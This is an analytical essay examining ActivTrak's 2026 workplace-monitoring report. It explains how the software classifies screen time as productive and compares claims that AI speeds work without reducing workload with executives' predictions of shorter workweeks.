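# The ActivTrak findings and the promise that AI would free workers' time

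## ActivTrak, its March 2026 report and how it measures work

ActivTrak is a software company in Austin, Texas, whose product records how employees use their work computers. On 11 March 2026, its research division, the Productivity Lab, released *The Amplified Workplace*, the fifth edition of its annual report on how people work. ActivTrak (2026) concluded that AI is making work faster and denser without reducing its amount. Two days later, Fortune (2026) contrasted the report with chief executives' assurances that AI would give employees more time for deep thinking.

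### The company and its software

ActivTrak sells employers software for employee monitoring, productivity management and workforce planning, and says on its home page that it has more than 9,500 organisations as customers. Its chief product officer, Javier Aldrete, writes in *How ActivTrak’s Behavioral Work Dataset Provides The Missing Link for AI Measurement* that more than a million people use computers with the software installed. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the employee-monitoring industry grew quickly during the coronavirus pandemic, and that thousands of employers now track where their workers are, how much they do and what they write to each other.

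Aldrete describes a few of ActivTrak's customers. MedRisk, a managed care company with more than 3,200 employees, had grown through acquisitions and could not tell whether staffing gaps between its business units reflected real differences in workload. Echo Global Logistics had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on in-house tools and wanted to know whether they worked, so it used the software's data to calculate how long each task took, by person and by team. ActivTrak says that Parts ASAP, an equipment supplier in the middle of 18 acquisitions, cut non-productive time by 42% in four months. The measures are for managers with questions like these, and the Productivity Lab has also applied them to AI.

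Employers install ActivTrak's software, a small program called the agent, on each work computer. According to ActivTrak, the agent records which application is in the active window, when the employee opened it and how long it was in use. It uses mouse movements, clicks and key presses to detect whether somebody is there, but does not log which keys the person presses. ActivTrak also says it does not use cameras, record video, or read or count emails. On some plans or by buying an add-on, employers can get more detail, including window titles, full web addresses, live views of the screen and screenshots triggered by an alarm. Connecting Outlook or Google Calendar adds the titles, descriptions and attendees of meetings. ActivTrak says employers can also limit collection to working hours or put a person on a do-not-track list.

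The logs can show that someone had an email program in front of them for forty minutes, but not whether that person wrote two messages or thirty, or whether any of them were necessary.

### The four data sets

The report draws on four data sets, labelled A to D. Data Set A, which supplies most of the figures, covers more than 443 million hours of computer activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025. According to ActivTrak's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), the companies range from small firms to large enterprises in more than 23 industries, including insurance, law, construction and cloud services. They are a fraction of ActivTrak's customers, and ActivTrak does not explain how it chose them. The sample leaves out employers that do not monitor their staff with this software, and it captures little of the work people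 do away from a screen.

The 443 million hours average about 2,700 per person. Someone at a screen for seven hours a day, 230 days a year, would have logged about 4,800 over the three years. Many of the employees therefore probably joined or left the sample during that time, which would make a comparison of 2023 with 2025 partly a comparison of different people. The previous edition used a different sample of 777 companies and 218,900 users, according to ActivTrak, so figures from one year's report are not strictly comparable with the next.

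Data Set B is much smaller, with 10,584 people at 376 companies, or about 6.5% of the employees in Data Set A. The lab compared these people's activity in the 180 days before they began using AI with their activity in the 180 days after. The statement that AI does not reduce workloads rests on this comparison. The 443 million hours in the report's opening lines come from Data Set A.

Data Set C is the only survey among the four data sets. It covers how ActivTrak's customers use AI and whether they measure its effects. People at 164 companies responded, but the report does not give the number of respondents.

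Data Set D is the part of the sample with location records, which show whether people worked at home or in an office. It covers 130,177 employees at 401 companies. That is four-fifths of the employees in Data Set A, the main sample, but little more than a third of the companies, so a few hundred larger employers account for most of the main sample's employees.

### One employee's day

ActivTrak uses its logs to calculate measures such as productive hours and focus time, whose definitions differ from the everyday meanings of those terms. A hypothetical employee, Ruth, can illustrate the arithmetic. She handles claims at an insurance company that uses ActivTrak's default settings.

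| Time | What Ruth does | How the software counts it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:10–8:40 | Jumps between email, the claims system and a spreadsheet | Multitasking, 30 min |
| 8:40–10:30 | Works through a file in the claims system | Focus, 1 h 50 min |
| 10:30–11:15 | Joins a video meeting | Collaboration, 45 min |
| 11:15–12:30 | Writes letters in a word processor | Focus, 1 h 15 min |
| 12:30–14:15 | Has lunch, then an hour's meeting in a conference room | Focus, 5 min; then nothing |
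| 14:15–14:35 | Reads a newspaper site | Unproductive, 20 min |
| 14:35–14:50 | Tries a new program that nobody has classified | Undefined, 15 min |
| 14:50–15:30 | Answers colleagues in a chat application | Collaboration, 40 min |
| 15:30–16:40 | Returns to the claims system | Focus, 1 h 10 min |
| 16:40–17:10 | Jumps between email, the claims system and a spreadsheet | Multitasking, 30 min |

Her *workday* is the nine hours between the first and last activity on her computer, including breaks. If she opened the same laptop at nine in the evening to check one message, her workday would grow to almost thirteen hours, unless her employer had limited tracking to office hours.

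Her *total time* is the time she spends on a computer screen, 7 hours 20 minutes. ActivTrak's guide to its time measures defines it as the sum of productive, unproductive and undefined time. The remaining 1 hour 40 minutes of the workday is time away from the desk. After two minutes without input, the agent switches from active to passive time, which still counts towards the total, and after five minutes it stops counting. The letter she left open at lunch therefore added five minutes to her productive time.

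In the report, *productive hours* are the daily time a person spends in applications and sites classed as productive. Ruth's total is 6 hours 45 minutes. It doesn't measure how many claims she settled or how well she settled them. Her hour in the conference room doesn't count, because she was not at a computer. ActivTrak can import such meetings from a calendar, but it adds them to a separate total called work time.

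ActivTrak divides productive time into collaboration, multitasking and focus, which do not overlap. Collaboration is any activity in chat or meeting software. Multitasking depends on "attention shifts". ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary* defines an attention shift, by default, as using more than two applications or sites within a minute, or flipping through more than about four screens. The software also counts activity in the next three minutes as multitasking, and ActivTrak calls this "attention residue".

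*Focus time* is the remaining work time, spent on a single task without interruptions, switches of attention or collaboration. Ruth has 4 hours 20 minutes of it, which is 59% of her total time, a figure called *focus efficiency*. The agent infers all this from the windows on her screen. Checking a policy against a medical report and a spreadsheet may be the most demanding thing a claims handler does all day, but it counts as multitasking if she moves between them quickly enough.

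AI use raises a similar difficulty. If Ruth had drafted her letters on ChatGPT's website, the software would have recorded time in an AI tool. An AI assistant built into her word processor would have been harder to detect. ActivTrak now sells a product that detects AI features inside some other websites, but according to the company it requires a recent version of the agent and a browser extension. The company announced the product in April 2026, after the report's data ended, so ActivTrak very probably logged most use of built-in AI in 2023–2025 as ordinary work in the host program.

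### Who decides what is productive, and how much is enough

ActivTrak's automatic system classifies more than 90% of activity time as productive or unproductive, using anonymised data from other customers, according to the company's *Activity Classification*. An employer can overrule it for the whole company or for one team, for example by counting a social media site as productive for marketing managers but unproductive for engineers. Manual classifications apply to past as well as future use of a site.

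The employer also sets the goal for productive hours. According to ActivTrak's *Insights Configuration*, administrators set a goal for the whole account, managers on some plans can set a different one for their own teams, and the most recent setting applies. The default is seven hours a day, or six for accounts created before 6 November 2024.

*Utilisation* compares a person's productive hours with that goal. With a goal of seven hours and the default margin of 20%, anyone averaging between 5 hours 36 minutes and 8 hours 24 minutes has *healthy* utilisation. A person above that range is *overutilised*, and a person below it is *underutilised*. Ruth's utilisation is healthy. Employers can set the margin anywhere from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the same day's work would make her overutilised with a six-hour goal and underutilised with an eight-hour goal.

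The share of employees with each label can change when newer accounts enter the sample or employers revise their goals, even if nobody's day has changed. An employee who averages eight productive hours is overutilised under the old default goal of six hours but healthy under the new default of seven. One who averages five hours goes from healthy to underutilised. (The glossary gives the old margin as 30% for some older accounts and ActivTrak's *Workload Balance* gives it as 20%, but both examples hold with either figure.) The report gives the margin only as "X%" and does not give the goals behind the labels.

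The lab derives two further measures from these labels. *Burnout risk* applies to employees who are overutilised more than 75% of the time in a year, which for someone with 230 working days would mean at least 173 days above the range, if the lab counts by days. *Disengagement risk* applies to those who are underutilised more than 75% of the time. Nobody asks employees whether they feel exhausted or bored, so the measures could miss Ruth even if she dreaded every morning, and could class a colleague who loves long days as at risk of burnout.

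Averages also depend on how the employer defines an active day, because ActivTrak divides productive hours by the number of active days. Suppose Ruth repeats her day five times and then works for one hour on Saturday. If Saturday counts as an active day, her daily average falls from 6 hours 45 minutes to about 5 hours 48 minutes, although she has worked more. ActivTrak recommends a minimum of two productive hours, which would keep that Saturday from counting as an active day.

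The glossary does not define "throughput" or "workload", the two nouns in the report's main conclusion that AI is "accelerating throughput without reducing workload". Throughput ordinarily means the amount of work people finish, and workload the amount they are expected to do. ActivTrak's software describes a team's workload as high when at least half its members are overutilised, but that also compares hours with a goal. The report contains no count of tasks assigned or completed. It is an open question in the debate over the findings whether time in applications can stand in for either.

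### The "AI Measurement Gap"

In the report, ActivTrak also uses the term *AI Measurement Gap* for the difference between how widely organisations have adopted AI and how well they can measure its effect on performance, strategy and the way people work. It calls closing this gap the central leadership challenge of 2026.

ActivTrak sells a product for closing the AI measurement gap. On 8 April, four weeks after the report came out, ActivTrak (2026) announced AI Insights, a paid add-on that shows employers which AI tools their staff use, how often, and how that use relates to productivity and utilisation. The announcement cited the report's figures on the number of AI tools per company. *Closing the AI Measurement Gap*, by Sarah Altemus, who manages the Productivity Lab, opens with the report's statistics, describes the gap as a serious threat to organisations, and ends by inviting readers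 to get in touch about the add-on. In December 2026 AI Insights was still in early access, open only to invited customers.

The gap may well be real, even though ActivTrak sells a remedy for it. Altemus cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which eight in ten leaders said that their organisations did not measure the return on AI or that they did not know whether their organisations did.

ActivTrak's commercial interest does not push the results in one obvious direction. The company gains when the effects of AI look important and hard to see, whether good or bad. Its sales page, *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, offers to show buyers whether AI improves productivity or frees capacity. Buyers would have less to investigate if the research found that AI plainly saved everyone an hour a day, or that it did nothing.

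ActivTrak's commercial interest is not by itself a reason to doubt the recorded times, because the agent logs minutes in the same way whatever the company hopes to sell. A company intent on alarming readers could also have left out the report's figures on the workday and burnout risk, which fit poorly with its more worrying passages. The interest could more easily affect later decisions about which people to compare, which results to put first, and when to call a rise in minutes a rise in workload. Outsiders cannot easily test those decisions. ActivTrak's terms in the 2025 edition make it the sole owner of the aggregated data, and the 2026 report gives totals, averages and percentages without the records behind them, so nobody outside the company can rerun the comparison with other people or dates.

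## What executives promised: fewer routine tasks, shorter hours, optional work

News outlets compared ActivTrak's report with predictions by technology executives. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026), a Fortune article of 13 March, cited three of these predictions. Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI had said that work would become optional, and Eric Yuan of the video-meeting company Zoom had said that companies would move to three- or four-day weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had predicted a "golden era" in which AI makes people "superhuman" in their roles, which is a claim about ability and implies nothing about hours.

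Executives have promised that AI will take over routine tasks, shorten the working week, and make paid work optional. Any of these promises could come true without the others. Ruth, the hypothetical claims handler, might never draft a standard letter again and still work nine hours a day. She might work three days a week and still depend on her wages. If she had an income without a job, she might work sixty hours a week because she enjoyed it.

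### Routine tasks

On Trevor Noah's podcast *What Now?* in November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called the near-term productivity gain from AI very exciting and said, "It's taking away part of the drudge work" (Fortune, 2023). He was describing tools that people already had, so people could check his claim immediately.

On 19 November 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared a stage with Musk at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. According to eWeek's *Jensen Huang and Elon Musk Say AI Will Rewrite Work* (2025), Huang said that everybody's job would be different and that tasks people now find mundane or arduous would become very simple. His example was radiology, where forecasters had expected AI to eliminate doctors' jobs early on. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang discuss* (2025), he argues that hospitals have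 instead hired more radiologists. He says that because AI speeds up the reading of images, radiologists can study more scans, talk longer with patients and take on more of them. By July 2026 he had shortened the argument to the slogan in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*.

Yuan told the New York Times in 2025 that AI would relieve staff of mundane tasks, ITPro reported. A later video interview, WSJ Leadership Institute's *Zoom's CEO Predicts AI Will Lead to a Three-Day Workweek*, describes AI agents doing this work. These are programs that carry out tasks for a user, unlike the ActivTrak agent, which logs activity. Yuan expects a shorter week, while Zoom's finance chief, Michelle Chang, says in the same video that people will spend less effort on navigating complex software and more on higher-value tasks.

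### A shorter week

Yuan has given the nearest date. In the New York Times interview, he asked why anyone would need to work five days a week if AI could improve everyone's life, and predicted that "every company will support three days, four days a week". In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him imagining a week of three or even two days, given "very mature AI technology". By April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he had told the Wall Street Journal that the week would shrink to three days within five years, or by about 2031.

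Goldman (2024), in *Zoom’s future isn’t video, it’s AI for work, says CEO Eric Yuan*, reported that Yuan himself cut back to five days a week after Zoom went public in 2019 but returned to six to steer the company through the AI boom. His case shows that a person can have early access to a labour-saving technology and respond by working more, though a chief executive's hours are poor evidence about anyone else's.

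Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, looks much further ahead. In October 2023 he told Bloomberg TV that the next generation would "probably be working three-and-a-half days a week", according to *JPMorgan’s Dimon Predicts 3.5-Day Work Week for Next Generation*. He repeated the figure to CBS in 2026 and gave a timeframe of thirty years, or around 2056, according to Burleigh (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon predicts AI will cut the workweek*. In his letter to shareholders of 6 April 2026, part of JPMorganChase's *2025 Annual Report*, he gave no figure or date, writing that AI "will eventually reduce the workweek in the developed world". He also wrote that AI will definitely eliminate some jobs, and that companies may deploy it faster than workers can adapt.

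Gates has said less about the working week than headlines suggest. In November 2023, he said hypothetically that if a society eventually needed people to work only three days a week, that would probably be fine, provided machines could make the food and other goods, according to Fox Business' *Bill Gates says using AI could lead to 3-day work week*. In February 2025, while discussing how much AI would change, he asked the television host Jimmy Fallon, "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" Fallon asked whether the world would still need humans, and Gates replied that it would not "for most things", a change he expected over the next decade, according to NBC DFW's *Bill Gates*. Fortune (2025) turned his question about the working week into a prediction that people might work two days a week in ten years. By December, Coacci (2025), in *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts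 you won’t have to work*, attributed to Gates the claim that employers would introduce a two-day week in less than a decade.

Huang's reputation for predicting a four-day week has a similar origin. In a Fox Business interview in August 2025, the host, Liz Claman, asked whether AI would move every country to a four-day week, as quoted by Gizmodo. Huang thought it probable, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will ‘probably’ bring 4-day work weeks*. But he also feared that people would be "busier in the future than now", because most companies have more ideas than they can pursue and any gain in productivity lets them start on the next one. He made the same argument when he appeared with Musk in November. At Stanford in April 2026, he joked that AI agents harass and micromanage their users, who are "busier than ever", Fortune (2026) reported.

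The two parts of Huang's answer are compatible, since someone can work four days a week and be busier on each of them. In ActivTrak's terms, that would be fewer hours at a higher work intensity. Some coverage has mentioned only the shorter week. In November 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus named Huang and Musk among the industry leaders who had said AI could bring shorter weeks, in the article *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*.

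### Optional work

Musk has held his view since at least November 2023, when Fortune (2023) contrasted his expectations about AI and jobs with Huang's. At the forum in November 2025 he said that work would be optional in the long term, "maybe it's 10, 20 years", like playing a sport or growing vegetables at home instead of buying them. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* also quotes his qualification that it will take "a lot of work to get to that point". He added that money could stop being relevant if AI and robotics continue to improve. On 30 November, on Nikhil Kamath's podcast *People by WTF*, he shortened his estimate to "less than 20 years", and perhaps as little as 10 or 15, according to Coacci. These estimates put the change between about 2035 and 2045.

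Musk's forecast depends on millions of robots. He has a commercial interest in them because he wants Tesla's Optimus humanoids to provide 80% of the company's value. The forecast also depends on people having an income without working, which a three-day week at full pay would not require. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk suggested a "universal high income" in 2024 but did not explain how it would work.

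Economists who spoke to Fortune raised different doubts. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania agrees that labour is heading towards full automation but thinks Musk's timetable is too short. She argues that robots are expensive and highly specialised, and that engineers have been improving machines for so long that each further step is harder. Two others raised questions that would remain even if the technology succeeded completely. Samuel Solomon of Temple University asked whether everyone would share in the wealth and whether governments would have the political will to pay people a basic income. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia pointed out that people now form many of their relationships at work and would have to find them elsewhere.

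### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He predicted that within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth, the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. People would have met their basic needs, and a fifteen-hour week, in three-hour shifts, would satisfy any remaining desire to work.

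Despite a world war, income per person in Britain and the United States has grown within the range Keynes predicted, but full-time employees in both countries still work about forty hours a week.

Economists offer several reasons. Higher productivity tends to raise hourly pay, which lets people afford more time off but also makes each hour off cost more in lost wages. Keynes relied on the first effect and gave little weight to the second. People also came to want things that did not exist in 1930. Robert Frank has argued that people judge their homes and schools by what others around them have, so a general rise in incomes leaves them wanting more. Richard Freeman has stressed that working long hours now can bring promotion and higher pay later. Many workers' pay has also grown more slowly than output, so they never had the full gain to spend on leisure.

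People did gain some of the leisure, but outside the working week. They now study for longer, take more paid holidays and spend more years in retirement, so working hours over a lifetime have fallen further than weekly hours.

### From faster tasks to fewer hours

Keynes's forecast and the modern ones share an argument, which runs as follows when written out in full:

1. New technology lets people do some of their tasks in less time.
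2. Other steps, such as instructing the AI and checking its output, do not use up the saving, so the same work takes fewer hours in total.
3. Whoever controls the saved hours turns them into time off, instead of using them to produce more or to employ fewer people.
4. Therefore people work fewer hours.

Executives who predict shorter weeks usually go straight from the first premise to the conclusion, as Yuan did in his question to the New York Times. Researchers can check the second premise by measuring how much time AI saves. The third, hidden premise concerns a decision, so better technology alone can't make it true.

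Suppose Ruth and eight colleagues each spend four hours a day on claim files, taking 60 minutes per file. Then an AI tool cuts that to 40 minutes.

| Use of the saved 20 minutes | Staff | Files per person per day | Time on files per person | Files by the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 9 | 4 | 4 h | 36 |
| Leisure | 9 | 4 | 2 h 40 min | 36 |
| More output | 9 | 6 | 4 h | 54 |
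| Fewer staff | 6 | 6 | 4 h | 36 |

The tool is equally good in the last three rows. Ruth goes home 80 minutes earlier in only one of them. If her employer cuts the team to six, the total time spent on files falls by a third, exactly as it does with leisure, but three people lose all their hours and the others lose none. "AI will reduce working hours" would then be true of the team and false of everyone still in it. (The employer could also keep the 60 minutes and ask for more careful decisions, as Huang's radiologists do when they spend longer with patients.)

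Ruth's computer log would look much the same whether the company produced more or employed fewer people, because she would spend four hours on files in either case. ActivTrak's software records that time, but distinguishing between the two outcomes would also require a count of files and a staff list.

Which row a company ends up in depends partly on demand. An insurer that receives 36 claims a day cannot settle 54, so it can either give its staff time off or employ fewer of them. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, described the second option to Lichtenberg: "If you’re productive, you are doing things more efficiently, you need less labor." Huang, by contrast, said at Stanford that Nvidia has a long list of things it would like to build and that its software engineers are busier than ever because AI saves them time on coding, according to Fast Company (2026). His disagreement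 with Yuan is largely about how much more work companies will want done.

Workers may be the ones who decide how to use the time AI saves. A freelance translator who finishes by noon can stop, and an employee with enough autonomy can sometimes do so quietly. But workers do not always choose time off. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person technology company for eight months and found that employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and often extended their days, frequently without instruction from managers. One of the researchers, Xingqi Maggie Ye, warned that employers can come to expect this voluntary extra work, PCWPlus reported.

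For most employees, the employer decides from the start what happens to saved time, because a contract fixes their hours. Monitoring software can reinforce this. Under ActivTrak's default settings, Ruth's usual day counts as healthy utilisation. If she finished the same four files and left 80 minutes earlier, her productive time would drop to 5 hours 25 minutes, putting her in the underutilised range. After enough such days in a year, she would be labelled a "disengagement risk". Her employer could prevent this by choosing to lower the productive-time goal.

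Competition limits the employer too. If Ruth's company gives everybody the 80 minutes off at full pay, its labour cost per file stays the same. A rival that raises output or cuts staff pays a third less in labour per file and can charge customers less. A company can afford to give workers the time if it has few competitors, or if shorter hours help it recruit and keep good people. Otherwise it may need all its rivals to shorten hours at the same time, which unions or the law would have to bring about.

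Working hours have fallen in this way before. Yuan likes to cite Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which started in 1913. Ford's management cut the working day to eight hours the following year and the week to five days in 1926. Congress spread the forty-hour week across much of American industry with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which made longer weeks more expensive by requiring overtime pay. In recent trials of the four-day week in Britain and North America, workers achieved the same results in 33 to 34 hours, according to Lichtenberg. The trials support the idea that hours can fall without loss of output, but they are not evidence that hours fall on their own, because the employers had agreed to shorten them beforehand.

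In April 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to test a 32-hour week without loss of pay. The trials would "hold output and service levels constant", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, and then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week or paid time off. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The proposal suggests that OpenAI does not expect faster work to shorten the week without incentives.

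### What data ending in December 2025 could test

ActivTrak's records end on 31 December 2025. Most of the executives' predictions are for much later dates, and Yuan and Dimon did not give their dates until 2026.

| Claim | Falls due | Can the records test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2023: AI is taking away part of the drudge work | Immediately | In part |
| Huang, 2025: people will be busier in the short term | Soon, no date given | In part |
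| Yuan, 2026: a three-day week | About 2031 | No |
| Musk, 2025: work becomes optional | About 2035 to 2045 | No |
| Dimon, 2026: a week of three and a half days | About 2056 | No |
| Dimon's letter, 2026: AI will "eventually" shorten the week | No date | No |

Yuan's forecast would look slightly more plausible if the average working week had started to shrink by 2025. But he made it conditional on mature AI and on agents that take over administrative work, and he can reasonably reply that the tools of 2023 to 2025 did not meet that condition. No data could disprove the prediction in Dimon's letter, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

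Gates's remark about drudge work is easier to challenge with ActivTrak's data, but the data still match his claim only loosely. If AI halves the time Ruth needs for an email and she then writes three times as many, her time in the email program rises by half. That would count against the claim that AI frees people from their inboxes, even though each message had become less of a chore. A fair test would need the number of messages, which ActivTrak does not count.

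ActivTrak addressed a different claim, one about the present. Burleigh quotes the report as describing a "prevailing assumption" that AI and modern work make the workday "lighter. Shorter. More manageable." The records include the length of the workday, so they can be used to test "shorter" directly. Hours at a computer are an indirect guide to "lighter" and "more manageable", which depend on how much people have to do and how they cope with it.

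Huang's short-term forecast comes closest to what ActivTrak concluded. He expected faster work to leave people busier, and ActivTrak reported faster and denser work with no reduction in its amount. If that conclusion holds, it supports his forecast and counts against the idea that AI tools were already lightening the working day in 2025. Some of the coverage nonetheless lists Huang among those who promised shorter weeks.

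## What changed after workers started using AI

To see what adopting AI changed, ActivTrak compared how 10,584 employees spent their time during the 180 days before adoption and the 180 days after it. Their time on email about doubled, their time in chat and messaging applications more than doubled, and no category of activity fell. ActivTrak concluded that the data is "unambiguous" and that "AI does not reduce workloads."

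| Activity | Change after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | +5% |
| Email | +104% |
| Chat and messaging | +145% |
| Business management tools | +94% |
| All measured work categories | +27% to +346% |
| Activities that decreased | None |

In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, Cal Newport quotes a Wall Street Journal article that gives human-resources and accounting software as examples of business management tools. The report does not name the category that rose by 346%. AI tools are an obvious candidate, since ActivTrak has an activity category called "AI Tools & Assistants". A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so if AI tools rose by 346%, people were already using them in the "before" period, and the lab must have dated adoption from something other than the first visit.

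The report does not define adoption. If opening an AI tool once counts, a person may have used very little AI in the following 180 days, and 9% of ActivTrak's AI users logged AI time in only one month. The lab also does not explain how it chose these 10,584 people, roughly a twelfth of the AI users in the main sample. If it required a full 180 days of records before and after adoption, and the records run from January 2023 to December 2025, everyone in the comparison started using AI between about July 2023 and July 2025. That would leave out the earliest adopters and anyone who changed employers within six months of starting to use AI.

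### Why collaboration rose by only 5%

The published changes are hard to reconcile with each other. In ActivTrak's *Glossary*, collaboration includes chat and meetings but not email. Let *c* be chat's share of collaboration time before people adopted AI, and suppose that their time in meetings stayed the same. Collaboration then grows by 1.45 × *c*, and for that to equal 5%:

*c* = 0.05 / 1.45 ≈ 0.034

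Chat would have made up about 3.4% of collaboration time, or less if meetings also grew. Its share could have been higher only if meetings fell.

In the main sample, the average employee spent 39 minutes a day on collaboration in 2023 and 52 minutes in 2025. If chat made up 3.4% of that time, it took between 1.3 and 1.8 minutes a day. These workers' chat time would then have risen from less than two minutes a day to three or four, which is remarkably little for office workers with Slack or Microsoft Teams. If meeting software is also one of the measured categories, the stated range means that it rose by at least 27%, as chat did, and the total for the two could not have grown by only 5%.

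One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the 145% counts sessions instead of minutes. The report's table gives the figure as time spent, but in ActivTrak's *ISMG Podcast Interview*, the lab writes of "145% more chat sessions". Someone who checks a chat window more often, for a few seconds each time, could have many more sessions but hardly any more minutes.

The lab may also have averaged each person's percentage change, and a few people who start from almost nothing can make that average very large. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical claims handler, chats for 40 minutes a day both before and after, while a colleague goes from one minute to four. Their changes of 0% and 300% average 150%, but their combined time rises only 7%, from 41 minutes to 44.

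A change of software is another possibility. ActivTrak gives Microsoft Teams as an example of a chat and messaging application and Zoom as an example of meeting software. If a company moved its video meetings from Zoom to Teams, those meetings could be recorded as chat time without anyone sending an extra message. But recorded meeting time would then have fallen, and the report lists no activity that fell. Employers can also change which categories count as collaboration, and one of the published figures may be wrong.

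ActivTrak's press release is inconsistent, reporting growth in "nearly every category measured" in one place and in every measured category in another. Perhaps the lab treats collaboration as a separate metric outside the range. That would explain why collaboration's 5% is below the stated minimum, but not how chat could rise so much without a similar rise in collaboration.

### From percentages to minutes

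A doubling of email time can mean five more minutes a day or an extra hour. ActivTrak published no starting minutes, so readers cannot add the percentages up to a heavier day. Applied to two invented employees, the same three percentages give very different results:

| Activity | Change | Light user, before | Extra time | Heavy user, before | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | +104% | 5 min | 5 min | 60 min | 62 min |
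| Chat and messaging | +145% | 2 min | 3 min | 30 min | 44 min |
| Business management tools | +94% | 3 min | 3 min | 20 min | 19 min |
| Total | | 10 min | 11 min | 110 min | 125 min |

The light user would barely notice the difference, while the heavy user would have lost two hours a day. The 5% rise in collaboration fits the light user better, at least for chat. On the main sample's averages, that rise amounts to two or three minutes a day for chat and meetings combined.

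If the measured categories cover all of a person's productive hours and each rose by at least 27%, the bottom of the range, then productive hours also rose by at least 27%, whatever the starting minutes were. With a 27% increase, someone who ended at the 2025 average of 6 hours 36 minutes would have started at about 5 hours 12 minutes and gained about 84 minutes a day.

None of ActivTrak's other figures show a change that large. Productive hours in the main sample rose by 19 minutes between 2023 and 2025, and *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) puts AI users only about 17 minutes a day ahead of non-users. People also spent 95% of their screen time in productive applications, which left only about 21 minutes a day to convert into work, so most of the 84 minutes would have had to come from breaks or a longer day. More probably, the measured categories cover only part of people's work,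 or the percentages measure something other than average daily minutes.

### Three minutes of AI a day

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of employees' total hours spent using AI tools rose from 0.1% to 0.8%. ActivTrak presents this as an eightfold increase, but AI use was still a small part of the day, rising from about 25 seconds to 3.3 minutes. These estimates use a total of about 6 hours 57 minutes a day, which is implied by productive hours of 6 hours 36 minutes at 95% of total time.

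This average includes the fifth of employees who did not use AI. Without them, it is about four minutes per user. Most users were below that, with 57% spending less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. At the other end, 3% of users spent 7% to 10% of their hours in them, or roughly 29 to 42 minutes a day.

It would be surprising if using AI for four minutes a day doubled the time people spent on email. Suppose Ruth spent half an hour a day on email before she tried ChatGPT. For her email time to rise by 104%, each minute with the chatbot would have to lead to seven or eight more minutes of email. That might happen on a day when she asks for a summary of a new regulation, sends it to twenty colleagues and spends the afternoon answering them, but it is much harder to believe as the average effect on thousands of people.

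The 0.8% figure is probably too low, because ActivTrak's software logged most built-in AI use as time in the host program. Some of the measured increase in email time could therefore be AI use. If Ruth's mail program had an AI assistant and she spent ten minutes a day asking it to rewrite her drafts, the software would count those ten minutes as email. *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026) reported that ActivTrak's autumn 2026 study does separate built-in AI from AI in a browser.

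Other evidence on regular AI users points to smaller changes in communication. In *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, Counts (2026) analysed logs from Microsoft's office software at several large international companies. Among people who used the AI system more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it (on average, more than once per working day), actions rose by 7.1% in communication applications and by 21.2% in applications such as Word. People read and organised email less. Counts measured actions and ActivTrak measured time, so both sets of figures could be right, but a doubling of email is hard to reconcile with a 7.1% rise in all communication.

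Employees' own accounts also differ from ActivTrak's figures. Frequent AI users told the polling company Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, and most reported no change in collaboration (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). People are poor at recalling how many minutes they spend on a task, but many would presumably notice if they were chatting more than twice as much.

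### Other explanations for the rise

AI may still have caused part of the increase. It makes messages, reports and slides easier to produce, and each one can create work for both the sender and the recipients. Newport quotes Aruna Ranganathan, a professor at Berkeley, who told the Wall Street Journal that "AI makes additional tasks feel easy and accessible, creating a sense of momentum". If this is the main cause, the rise should begin when people start using AI and be larger for those who use it more. ActivTrak's published figures for these categories do not show either pattern.

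A new job or project could lead someone both to start using AI and to spend more time on email. Suppose Ruth becomes a team leader in March. Her employer gives her a ChatGPT licence, and she now has eight people to message, leave to approve and a budget to check. Her time in email, chat and business management tools rises after she adopts AI, but it would have risen anyway. The 94% increase in time spent in business management tools fits this explanation fairly well, because a promotion would give a claims handler a reason to spend longer in human-resources software, and there is no obvious reason a chatbot would.

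ActivTrak's report makes this more likely, because it describes the employees who adopt AI as high performers who are "doing more — not the same amount more efficiently". Altemus (2026), in *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, likewise writes that high performers lead adoption and use AI to increase output. Managers tend to give such people more responsibility. Comparing each person with themselves over time controls for constant traits, such as Ruth's diligence, but not for responsibilities that were already growing. The report also does not define "high performer", and because it does not measure output, it cannot show whether these people did more work or took longer over it.

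Microsoft researchers Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 software engineers for 43 weeks to see whether they completed more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, when they used an AI coding assistant heavily. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Here too, a week of heavy AI use might just be a busy week, so they held coding and browser time constant. With these held constant, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of AI use than in weeks without it.

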